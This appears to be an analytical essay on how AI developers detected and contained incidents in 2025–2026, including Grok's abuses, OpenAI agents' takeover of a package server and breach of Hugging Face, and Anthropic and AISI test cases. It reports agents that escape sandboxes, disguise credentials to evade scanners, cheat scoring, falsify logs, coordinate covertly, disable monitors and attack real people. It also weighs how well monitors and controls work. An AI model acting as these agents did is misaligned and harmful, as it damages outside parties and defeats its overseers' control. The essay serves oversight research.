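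Less than eight weeks later, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update had accidentally restored a set of outdated instructions. The update went live at about 11 p.m. and ran for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI wrote that it had noticed the replies in the morning, so the update stayed live for at least three hours after that. Tighter control over employees who edit the prompt would not necessarily prevent a fault introduced by a software update.

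A week later, xAI announced that it had "immediately investigated & mitigated" two more problems (quoted in Willison, 2025). When users asked Grok for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" jokes. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk had said. The company changed the prompts again.

The harm was far greater the next winter, when people on X used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. On January 2, 2026, news outlets reported that Grok had admitted "lapses in safeguards," but the chatbot had written that in reply to a user. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a similar "apology" was also the chatbot's output and that the company had been silent for days. xAI restricted image editing to paying users on January 9. On January 14, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account on the platform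 from editing real people into revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot and authorities in Britain and California had opened investigations, as Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* counts at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used an AI tool to classify a sample and estimated about three million sexualized images of adults and children over 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that this estimate does not separate altered photographs of real people from invented images.

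The January restrictions stopped the flood of images from Grok's public account, but they were only a partial fix. When nine reporters tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), it still produced sexualized images of people even after the reporters told it those people did not consent. In October, *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reported that the company was still adding limits to the separate Grok app.

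European law requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three reports. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and its controls as "managed." Vergnolle also cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, the year xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring.

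### OpenAI's pause of July 2026

OpenAI published a stronger example on July 20, 2026, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. The company had given a limited group of staff access to a model that can work on one problem for very long periods and had recently disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model then failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

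One failure came in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to submit them to a public code repository. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and submitted its work publicly. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised a login credential and wrote in its notes that it was doing so to get around the scanner.

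OpenAI paused access and rebuilt its safeguards. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of checking one action at a time, and that can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, it reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

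This is closer to a safeguard success than the GPT-4o rollback. OpenAI had deliberately restricted and monitored access, and those two measures kept the harm small after the sandbox failed. The evidence for the rebuilt safeguards is thinner. OpenAI did not publish how many actions the monitor caught or missed, and it acknowledged that a replayed model does not always attempt the same thing again. One miss it rated as low severity was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out before it ran. The damage might have been slight anyway, but the timeout was luck, and the severity rating should reflect what the command would have done.

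### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment," the practice of releasing a system to a few people, watching how it behaves, fixing the faults and then widening access. There is a good case for this practice, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a new model will do, especially when it works for days in environments the testers did not build. Some faults will therefore appear only in use, and it is better to find them when 100 people have access than when 100 million do. Each fault found also improves the next round of tests. OpenAI found that when models improved on tests derived from real incidents, they also behaved more safely in actual use.

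Critics of the practice also have to propose something better. Longer lab testing helps, but the lab will still differ from the world, and a developer that tested only there before releasing a model to everyone would discover the remaining faults at the largest possible scale. Not releasing a model avoids those faults but also loses whatever good the model would have done.

The argument shows that a limited release is safer than a wide one, but not that it is safe. Whether it is safe depends on the harm and on who has the model. OpenAI's post supports only the weaker claim, since it describes tests that had missed something important.

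### When rollback works

A rollback can only protect people from harm that someone notices. Microsoft learned of Bing's threats because users published them, and OpenAI learned of ChatGPT's flattery in April the same way. The users most harmed by flattery may enjoy it and give it a thumbs-up instead of reporting it.

A small first release can also miss a rare harm. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update raised the share to 0.10%, a company would have to compare two groups of about 148,000 users each to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. It would also have to measure signs of psychosis, not only approval. The test itself would leave about 44 more people in distress. A smaller test would hurt fewer people but would probably miss the effect, and the company would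 then release the update to everyone.

The harm also has to be slow compared with the company's response. If harm arrives at a steady rate *r*, the amount done before a rollback finishes is

harm = *r* × (time to notice + time to decide + time to withdraw).

Grok produced 1.8 million images in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. Even if a company had noticed the problem and decided to withdraw the feature instantly, a 24-hour rollback like OpenAI's for GPT-4o would have let through another 200,000 images. A quick partial measure, such as OpenAI's change to the system prompt on Sunday night, can matter more than the full rollback.

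A fast rollback can restore the software, but it can't take back information that has already spread. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission that its long-running model had made, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one by a model from Anthropic. The leaked method was a harmless training trick, but closing the page would have achieved little if the model had leaked a password, a private medical file or a recipe for a weapon.

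The developer must also control every copy of the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the faulty version. A company that does control every copy may still not withdraw the model completely. OpenAI had the technical power to withdraw GPT-4o in August 2025 but gave way to its customers. When it finally removed the model from ChatGPT, it kept GPT-4o available to outside developers for use in their own products.

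Finally, a rollback needs a sound earlier version to return to, and the March version of GPT-4o was not one. xAI had a similar difficulty. In February 2025 it removed the instructions that had shielded Musk and Trump, but Grok's answers about them stayed softer than they had been before the instructions were added. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also steering the chatbot in ways other than the prompt.

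### What a postmortem can prove

A good postmortem can show that a company understands the fault. The best evidence is an experiment in which removing the suspected cause makes the fault disappear. xAI did something like this in July 2025, when it altered parts of Grok's instructions in turn and identified three lines that had made the chatbot echo extremist posts. OpenAI was more tentative in explaining the April update. It wrote that each of the changes "may have played a part" and published no experiment that separated their effects.

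Understanding one fault does not show that a company would catch a different one. xAI's explanations in 2025 may all have been true and its repairs may all have worked, but the trouble still returned by a new route each time, first through an employee's edit, then a software update, then a web search, and then an image tool. Postmortems also cover only the faults that somebody noticed. OpenAI wrote two about the version that users mocked for a weekend, while the milder version stayed in service for months. On the day OpenAI described its rebuilt safeguards, it also linked its own agents to a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

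Some repairs reach beyond the fault that prompted them. A monitor that follows whole sessions could catch many kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI has not yet seen, and a rule that lets testers' doubts block a launch could stop faults unrelated to flattery. To show that its repairs reach this far, OpenAI would have to test the monitor on kinds of misbehavior its designers had not studied, or report a launch that testers had stopped. The replay could not show this because it used situations in which OpenAI already knew the model had misbehaved. The quiet weeks after access resumed are also hard to interpret as evidence, because OpenAI did not publish how many sessions the model ran or how often it tried to get around its limits.

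## The contained outage that preceded the Hugging Face breach

On July 5, 2026, two weeks before OpenAI connected its agents with the breach of Hugging Face, its security staff dealt with a seemingly smaller incident in which agents under test had taken over an internal server and sent it so much traffic that it failed. Staff took the server offline, closed the hole the agents had used and replaced it with a rebuilt server. The harm had stayed inside the company, and the tests resumed on July 7. Agents were on the internet again on July 8, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face.

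Two reports, both published on August 26, describe this sequence. One is OpenAI's technical account of what its agents and staff did. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the findings of two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, after six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited that review to events from June 26 to July 13 and excluded its safeguards, its response and how the behavior arose in training. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before July 6. OpenAI's own report is therefore nearly the only source for May and June, and for what its staff knew at any point.

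### Notes on a package server

OpenAI's sandboxes restrict the agents' internet access, but agents often need to install software. The company therefore ran an internal package server, JFrog's Artifactory, that fetched software from outside and passed it to them. Many agents shared one login for it.

On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, and once tried to make the package server fetch the files. This failed but left a file on the server. On May 12, another agent, which was missing a protein database, deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, until the server had become a message board. They did this with the login OpenAI had given them, without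 exploiting a security flaw. By May 26, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server, partly by using information on the board.

OpenAI reconstructed most of this later, but around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw some cases of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team concluded or whether it alerted anyone who could stop the runs, and it lists no fix before July.

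On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws, used a previously unknown flaw in the server to make themselves administrators. They also created new administrator accounts. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the internal network. The responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and worked out that its agents were using the server to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

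OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. One possible reason is that ExploitGym is meant to make models hack things, so a hacking alert from that test would have seemed less strange than one from anywhere else. The responders do not seem to have found the new administrator accounts, which were discovered only on July 5. The run continued, and by June 29 agents were running their own code on the server.

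### The repair of July 5 and 6

The takeover was discovered because the agents overloaded the server, which became unavailable late on July 4. A monitoring alert followed on July 5, and responders trying to restore the service found the unauthorized account and the agents' code. If the agents had sent less traffic, the takeover might have lasted longer.

Staff took the server offline the day they saw the takeover, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on July 6. New runs no longer received the shared login, and staff had blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and limited the kinds of request that agents could send. They also reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI told the reviewers that the rebuild also erased the messages on the board. Around midday UTC, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through the new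 server and failed each time.

By that evening, an alert had led to an investigation that found an intrusion, and the repair had passed its first tests, so the episode could have looked like a safeguard success. But all of the fixes concerned the server and its logins. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or why it mattered that agents were communicating. The responders of June 27 had identified the board nine days earlier, but that information had not reached the people who decided what to repair.

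### From the restart to the disclosure

| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What people knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| July 7 | Began new ExploitGym runs | OpenAI approved the restart |
| July 8 | Reached a public website at 00:06 and started new message boards later that day | OpenAI records no response |
| July 9 | Escaped their sandboxes and took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running | OpenAI records no response |
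| July 10 | Found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board | OpenAI records no response |
| July 11 | Obtained credentials from Hugging Face's own servers at 04:38 and ran commands there by 16:07 | OpenAI records no response |
| July 12 | Gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data | Many agents had stopped at about 01:30, and the reviewers could not find out why |
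| July 13 | Copied private source code, then lost access | Hugging Face shut them out |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Used keys left behind by earlier agents to take over OpenAI's package server again | A monitoring alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company |
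| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

The repaired server kept agents off the internet for less than two days. The first of the new agents in the reviewers' data started at about 21:00 on July 7, and one got through after roughly three hours of renewed testing. OpenAI's next alert came more than 11 days after that.

Hugging Face found the intruder first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, though the company did not yet know whose system it was. The company had found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with its public models and datasets. Its later forensic timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The timeline begins two days before OpenAI's date for the break-in because it includes the agents'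 preparations on other companies' systems.

OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident. Its staff contacted Hugging Face on July 20 to have some stolen credentials replaced, and found that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favorite detail.

The alert on July 19 led staff to stop the runs, but that took them five and a half hours. In the meantime, agents read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of passwords and keys. These agents ran on a different internal model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They got back into the server using material that agents that had broken in earlier had left in a readable part of it.

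### Fixing the route and fixing the cause

The repairs of July 5 and 6 closed the path by which agents had taken over the server, but did not address why agents were looking for one. In terms of Bouke's two factors, the repairs lowered the chance that a known kind of attempt would succeed but did not reduce the number of attempts.

The new message boards are good evidence that the cause had survived. On July 8, some agents started one on the rebuilt server. About five hours later, an agent that did not know about the first board started another, which became the main one. Seven hours after finding that it could create folders on the server, this agent had concluded that nobody could solve its task in the intended way and had noticed that other agents were using the server. It left them a request for help, and within three hours more than 50 agents had joined.

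OpenAI attributes the behavior to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It found that training had encouraged both the persistence and the messaging.

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be exploited in the required way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. The problem also arose outside ExploitGym. The agents in May had started looking for other routes after training tasks turned out to need files they could not get.

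OpenAI had trained the internal model behind most of the attack to keep working on hard problems for a long time, and the model rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. The chance that an agent joined the board and the attack rose with its reasoning effort and could also rise with the difficulty of its task. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy, because the test was meant to find the limit of what the models could do.

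Reinforcement learning can strengthen methods that the designers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but its tools could not set one, so it took control of the machine and changed the time directly. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that such probing became more common as training went on. Data sharing between agents that were not supposed to communicate also rose sharply.

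OpenAI writes that the internal model had been trained while agents had the improvised message board and internet access through the server, so the earlier episodes may have become part of its training. OpenAI thinks this training probably made using the server as a message board more obvious to the agents. Staff could wipe the server in a day, but this did not change a model that had already learned to look for such things.

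The July repair can be defended. Security teams usually can't change what an attacker wants, so they close holes, and a sandbox with no holes would contain any agent, however determined. Nobody could have retrained the model between July 5 and July 7, and OpenAI learned how the behavior had developed only after the breach, by reviewing millions of past runs. Leaving out the 198 unsolved tasks would also have made a new ability harder to detect early, since it would show first on the hardest tasks.

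But the staff had easier options than retraining. They could have kept the tests paused until they understood why agents had attacked the server, limited how long agents could reason, or assigned someone to watch for a new message board. They could also have removed the package server from the test environment, which would have closed every route through it. OpenAI did this after July 20, when it also moved all such runs into stronger sandboxes. By July 25 it had stopped training and running the model. But when the tests first resumed, the server could still reach the internet, and many of the tens of thousands of agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. With that many agents searching for days, a single remaining flaw was likely to be enough for some to get out.

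Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's August plan partly reflects this view. Along with stricter isolation, it includes training that penalizes this behavior and thresholds for stepping in when it appears during a training run. The training and thresholds address the cause, though OpenAI had not yet published evidence that they worked.

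### Where the two reports differ

| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Why did agents attack Hugging Face? | To find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| Did agents falsify records of their actions? | No attempt it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use | At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain some falsified actions, all apparently small trials |
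| How many tasks were impossible? | No model had ever solved 22% | The test's developers estimate 30–40% |
| Did anything slow the attack before Hugging Face shut agents out? | Its list of key events mentions nothing | Many agents stopped at once early on July 12, probably because something outside them ended their runs |

The disagreement over motive affects what counts as a fix. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the joint review, within four hours agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They could calculate the expected answer to any task, so they had no need to steal it. They held back because they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had not set up that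 check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they calculated. They broke into another company largely to learn how to defeat the check they expected, and taking the answers off the internet would not have removed that motive.

The evidence for the motive is weaker than the contrast suggests. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed an interest in finding solutions or other agents' runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack, sorted these agents' reasoning. The reviewers did not have time to check its work in detail, and they acknowledge that they could not rule out that it misled them.

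The figures for impossible tasks are also hard to reconcile. No model should ever have solved a truly impossible task, so the impossible tasks should be a subset of the unsolved ones, yet the estimate for impossible tasks is larger than the number of unsolved tasks. The developers may have overestimated, or models may have reached some correct answers by a method other than the one the task required. In the second case, OpenAI's list of unsolved tasks omits some tasks that could push an agent toward cheating.

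OpenAI calls the breach an "outlier scenario" that came from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events." One of the reviewers, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot. The events of May and June favor the reviewer's description. By the end of June, agents had already faced impossible tasks, left each other messages, reached the internet, used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials and made themselves administrators of the server, though not all in one run against an outside company. OpenAI had not connected these events by July.

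### Would the production guardrails have caught it?

OpenAI claims in a section heading of its report that guardrails it uses in production "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe." It had switched some of them off because it cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to. If the claim is right, the breach is weaker evidence about the safeguards on products that customers use. OpenAI supports the claim with tests of three guardrails.

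Classifiers are safeguards that detect dangerous requests and replies. OpenAI reports that they would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues also think classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they did not test this. But ExploitGym asks for hacking, so a classifier that blocks hacking would have prevented the breach by blocking the evaluation itself. That is useful protection for a public chatbot, but it does not show that the classifier could tell an agent doing its assigned exercise from one attacking Hugging Face.

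The next guardrail is a system prompt that tells the model to stay within bounds, combined with the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the production version of the prompt and harness could reduce these attacks to less than 1% of their previous rate. OpenAI calls the harness Codex, its coding tool, in one passage and ChatGPT in another. It does not publish the original rate or the number of runs.

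If the reduction had applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have been left. They might have achieved very little, because the agents depended heavily on one another's discoveries, but a single agent found both the first working Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract data from its servers. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a prompt would keep working after days of work surrounded by other agents' messages. Many agents already recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

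OpenAI's third guardrail, called auto-review, has a second model examine any action that needs special permission, then block it or ask the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on a set of recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. This is the most relevant test because it used the agents' real behavior, but replaying old runs cannot show what the agents would have tried once a reviewer started blocking them. During the attack, agents that met a barrier often looked for a way around it, and some found a way to make a harmless command appear in the record while another one ran. Setting this up left visible traces, so a reviewer might have caught it early.

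OpenAI makes a similar claim for its new monitoring of agents' written reasoning, saying that the system it now uses would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. As in its replay of the long-running model's failures, OpenAI judged the monitor by misbehavior it already knew about. Nobody outside the company has tested any of these claims, which fell outside the reviewers' scope. The reviewers also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now argues that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

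OpenAI's tests give some reason to think its customers were less exposed to this behavior than its own research systems were. But the tests do not show that existing safeguards were sufficient, because the safeguards where the agents ran had failed. A team saw the message board in May, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, two weeks before the breach. The people who investigated the alarm understood much of what was happening but let the run continue.

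OpenAI's August plan addresses this more directly than the guardrail tests do. Severe alerts from the new monitoring now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the on-call staff on June 27 would have had to stop the run, because they had already confirmed that the alert was real.

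## What stopped the other agent incidents of 2026

Under OpenAI's new rule, its own staff would stop a runaway agent, but in July the victim, Hugging Face, had to shut the agents out. Between late July and November 2026, companies, governments and journalists made public at least 13 other cases in which agents did things nobody had authorized. Most caused little harm. The table lists what ended each one, as far as is publicly known.

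Most of the facts below come from the developers, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and from Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Hindustan Times reports the latest case, which OpenAI disclosed on November 18. "Unclear" means these accounts don't settle the point.

| When (2026) | What the agent did | Time to discovery | Who found it or made it public | What ended it or kept it small |
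|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's systems | About seven months | Anthropic, in a second review | Unclear |
| April–July | Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs | Under four months | Anthropic, in its first review | Unclear |
| April–July | Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package | Under four months | Anthropic, in its first review | Outsider: the software repository removed it |
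| April–July | An internal Anthropic model broke into a company's application | Under four months | Anthropic, in its first review | The model's own restraint |
| May | Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems | Unclear; public in September | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry | Unclear |
| May 28 and June 9 | Agents, possibly OpenAI's, tried to hack Library and Archives Canada | Up to four months | Transluce, a research lab | Inability: the attempts failed |
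| June 18 | An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Unclear; public after 14 weeks | Australia's prime minister | Unclear |
| Unclear; public in August | A Meta model changed another company's internal systems | Unclear | The Information, a news site | Unclear |
| July 18 | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder | Unclear; public after 12 weeks | Anthropic | Outsider: the site marked it as spam |
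| July 25–28 | Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people during an AISI test | Three days at most | AISI's security monitoring | Outsider: a maintainer refused the code; AISI then stopped all runs |
| October 3 | A GPT-6.1 Sol agent switched off security alerts at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | Unclear |
| October 6 | A GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | Unclear |
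| Autumn | An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy email secretly | Unclear; public within weeks | OpenAI | Apparent restraint: it never ran them |

In seven of the 13 cases, it is unclear why the harm stayed small. In the other six, the main reason was outsiders in three cases, the model's own restraint in two and its lack of ability in one. A developer's or tester's own safeguard was not the main reason in any of these six, though AISI's monitoring stopped anything that might have followed. Chance, which has no row of its own in the table, also contributed in several cases.

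The outsiders' defenses included ordinary safeguards. Automatic security systems at PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, took down Mythos 5's package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Such defenses will still exist next time, so they lower the risk that an escaped agent causes a disaster, but they are not evidence that the developer's own safeguards work.

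### A monitor that acted, after a maintainer had refused

A safeguard helped more in AISI's case than in the others. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to retrieve protected data from simulated networks. AISI had left the internet open and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

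In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried the intended methods and failed. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), it then wrongly assumed that an outside project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, belonged to the simulated target. It submitted malicious code to the project and invented people to vouch for it. According to The Record, a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, and the agent then rewrote its change history and claimed it had included the code by accident. The project's maintainer refused the code, and refused it again when the fake accounts pressed for it.

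On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Nine days earlier, OpenAI's staff had needed five and a half hours to stop their runs. The speed mattered because one agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents had followed those instructions.

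AISI had a working alarm and people who acted on it. But the attack on the project had failed before they acted, at least if Infobae is right that the run ended when its allotted time ran out, after the maintainer's second refusal. The alarm was a general one for unusual traffic, and it went off because the agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. An agent that had not needed Tor might have continued unnoticed. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran, and that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance." Under only slightly worse conditions, such as a less careful maintainer, the attack might have succeeded, so the episode was a narrow escape followed by a good response.

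Nobody could have relied on the model to stop, either. For Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, researchers restarted the model from points in the recorded run and watched what it did. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that from one point just before the attack, Mythos 5 began it in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Inserting a warning beforehand that real people could be hurt reduced Mythos 5's rate to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model gave it up in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. Infobae writes that Anthropic calls this "momentum", meaning that after several steps the model treated its plan as already validated in its own progress notes.

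AISI found the model even harder to deter. It gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The rate of attack did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The results may differ because a summary of past actions already gives the model some of that momentum. In AISI's technical report on the same work, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also found that the model often attacked in situations where it said attacking would harm real people if asked directly. They saw similar results in other developers' models.

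### Three breached organizations, and a fourth

Anthropic began looking for incidents of its own on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments.

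Mythos 5 got past nearly every barrier that should have stopped it from publishing its package. The sandbox was open, nobody was watching the logs in real time, and neither company had reviewed the transcripts thoroughly enough to notice afterwards. The model's safety training had some effect, since early in the run it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay." It then argued itself out of the objection, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. PyPI's rules for opening an account slowed it down. It needed an email address, which required a phone number, and it tried to get money to pay for the number before finding a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

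One of the 15 systems that ran the package was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's removal of the package prevented more installations but could not undo that access. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organizations in its first review, and neither had noticed anything.

Restraint turned out differently in the other models' runs. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that it was attacking a real company and carried on anyway. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task but could not, and went on to break into a third party's systems. Giving that model a way to quit would presumably have taken little effort.

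The internal research model is the only one of the four that stopped on its own, which at first made it look like the most reassuring of Anthropic's cases. It had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real. In July, Anthropic listed the stop among its reasons for "cautious optimism," while warning that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Anthropic then replayed the run, and in most replays the model kept attacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concedes that the original stop "may have been a lucky outcome."

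### Misconfiguration as an explanation

*AI agents are going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta gave much the same defense, which was that someone had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. Irregular was the testing partner in all three cases. Meta added that its model had not escaped a sandbox, and an Irregular spokesperson told Associated Press that the Meta episode involved the problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

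This explanation has considerable merit. The exercises instructed models to attack a target, and realistic test networks contain many things that look like real companies. In one Anthropic exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. A model that treats everything it can reach as part of the exercise has misjudged its situation, which is different from deciding to harm someone. The mistake is also easy to prevent. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope, and it believes none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Many security experts said basic controls could have prevented many of the wider run of incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

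But isolation was the main safeguard in these tests. Anthropic runs its models there without the filters it puts on public products, and it says this is safe only if the evaluation is contained. Blaming the configuration therefore means admitting that the safeguard was missing. It was missing as early as January, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed until late July. Three developers relied on the same contractor, and none of them caught the fault before their models had entered other organizations' systems, so the problem went beyond one company's carelessness.

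Misconfiguration also doesn't explain AISI's case, where internet access was intentional. Some of AISI's runs had a different error, a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and misbehaved anyway. OpenAI's agents worked around the limits on their access. OpenAI researcher Kai Chen told Fried and Sabin that the company's incidents came from both weak security controls and models that had improved faster than expected.

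Anthropic has retreated from the strong form of the explanation that its models thought they were in a simulation. In July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models kept writing that they were in one. By September it had edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 at various points in the run and found that making it more obvious that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did. The model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding run were much more likely to read it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased toward whatever let it continue, and that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

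The companies' other defense is that customers get a better-protected product. AISI makes the same point about its own test, whose conditions no member of the public would have had. Anthropic tried its safeguards on the recorded incidents:

| Safeguard | Result on the three main incidents |
|---|---|
| Filters for cyberattacks on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model | Would have blocked all three |
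| Filters on autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of three |
| New monitors that block actions live | Caught the behavior reliably |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident, caught the others |

These results are better evidence than a general assurance, and Anthropic published the failure along with the successes. The monitor that failed had accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Like OpenAI's replays, the tests used known incidents. The argument that released products are better protected applies only to the public, and most of these incidents happened in tests that the companies had chosen to run without the filters. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

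### Agents that switched off their monitors

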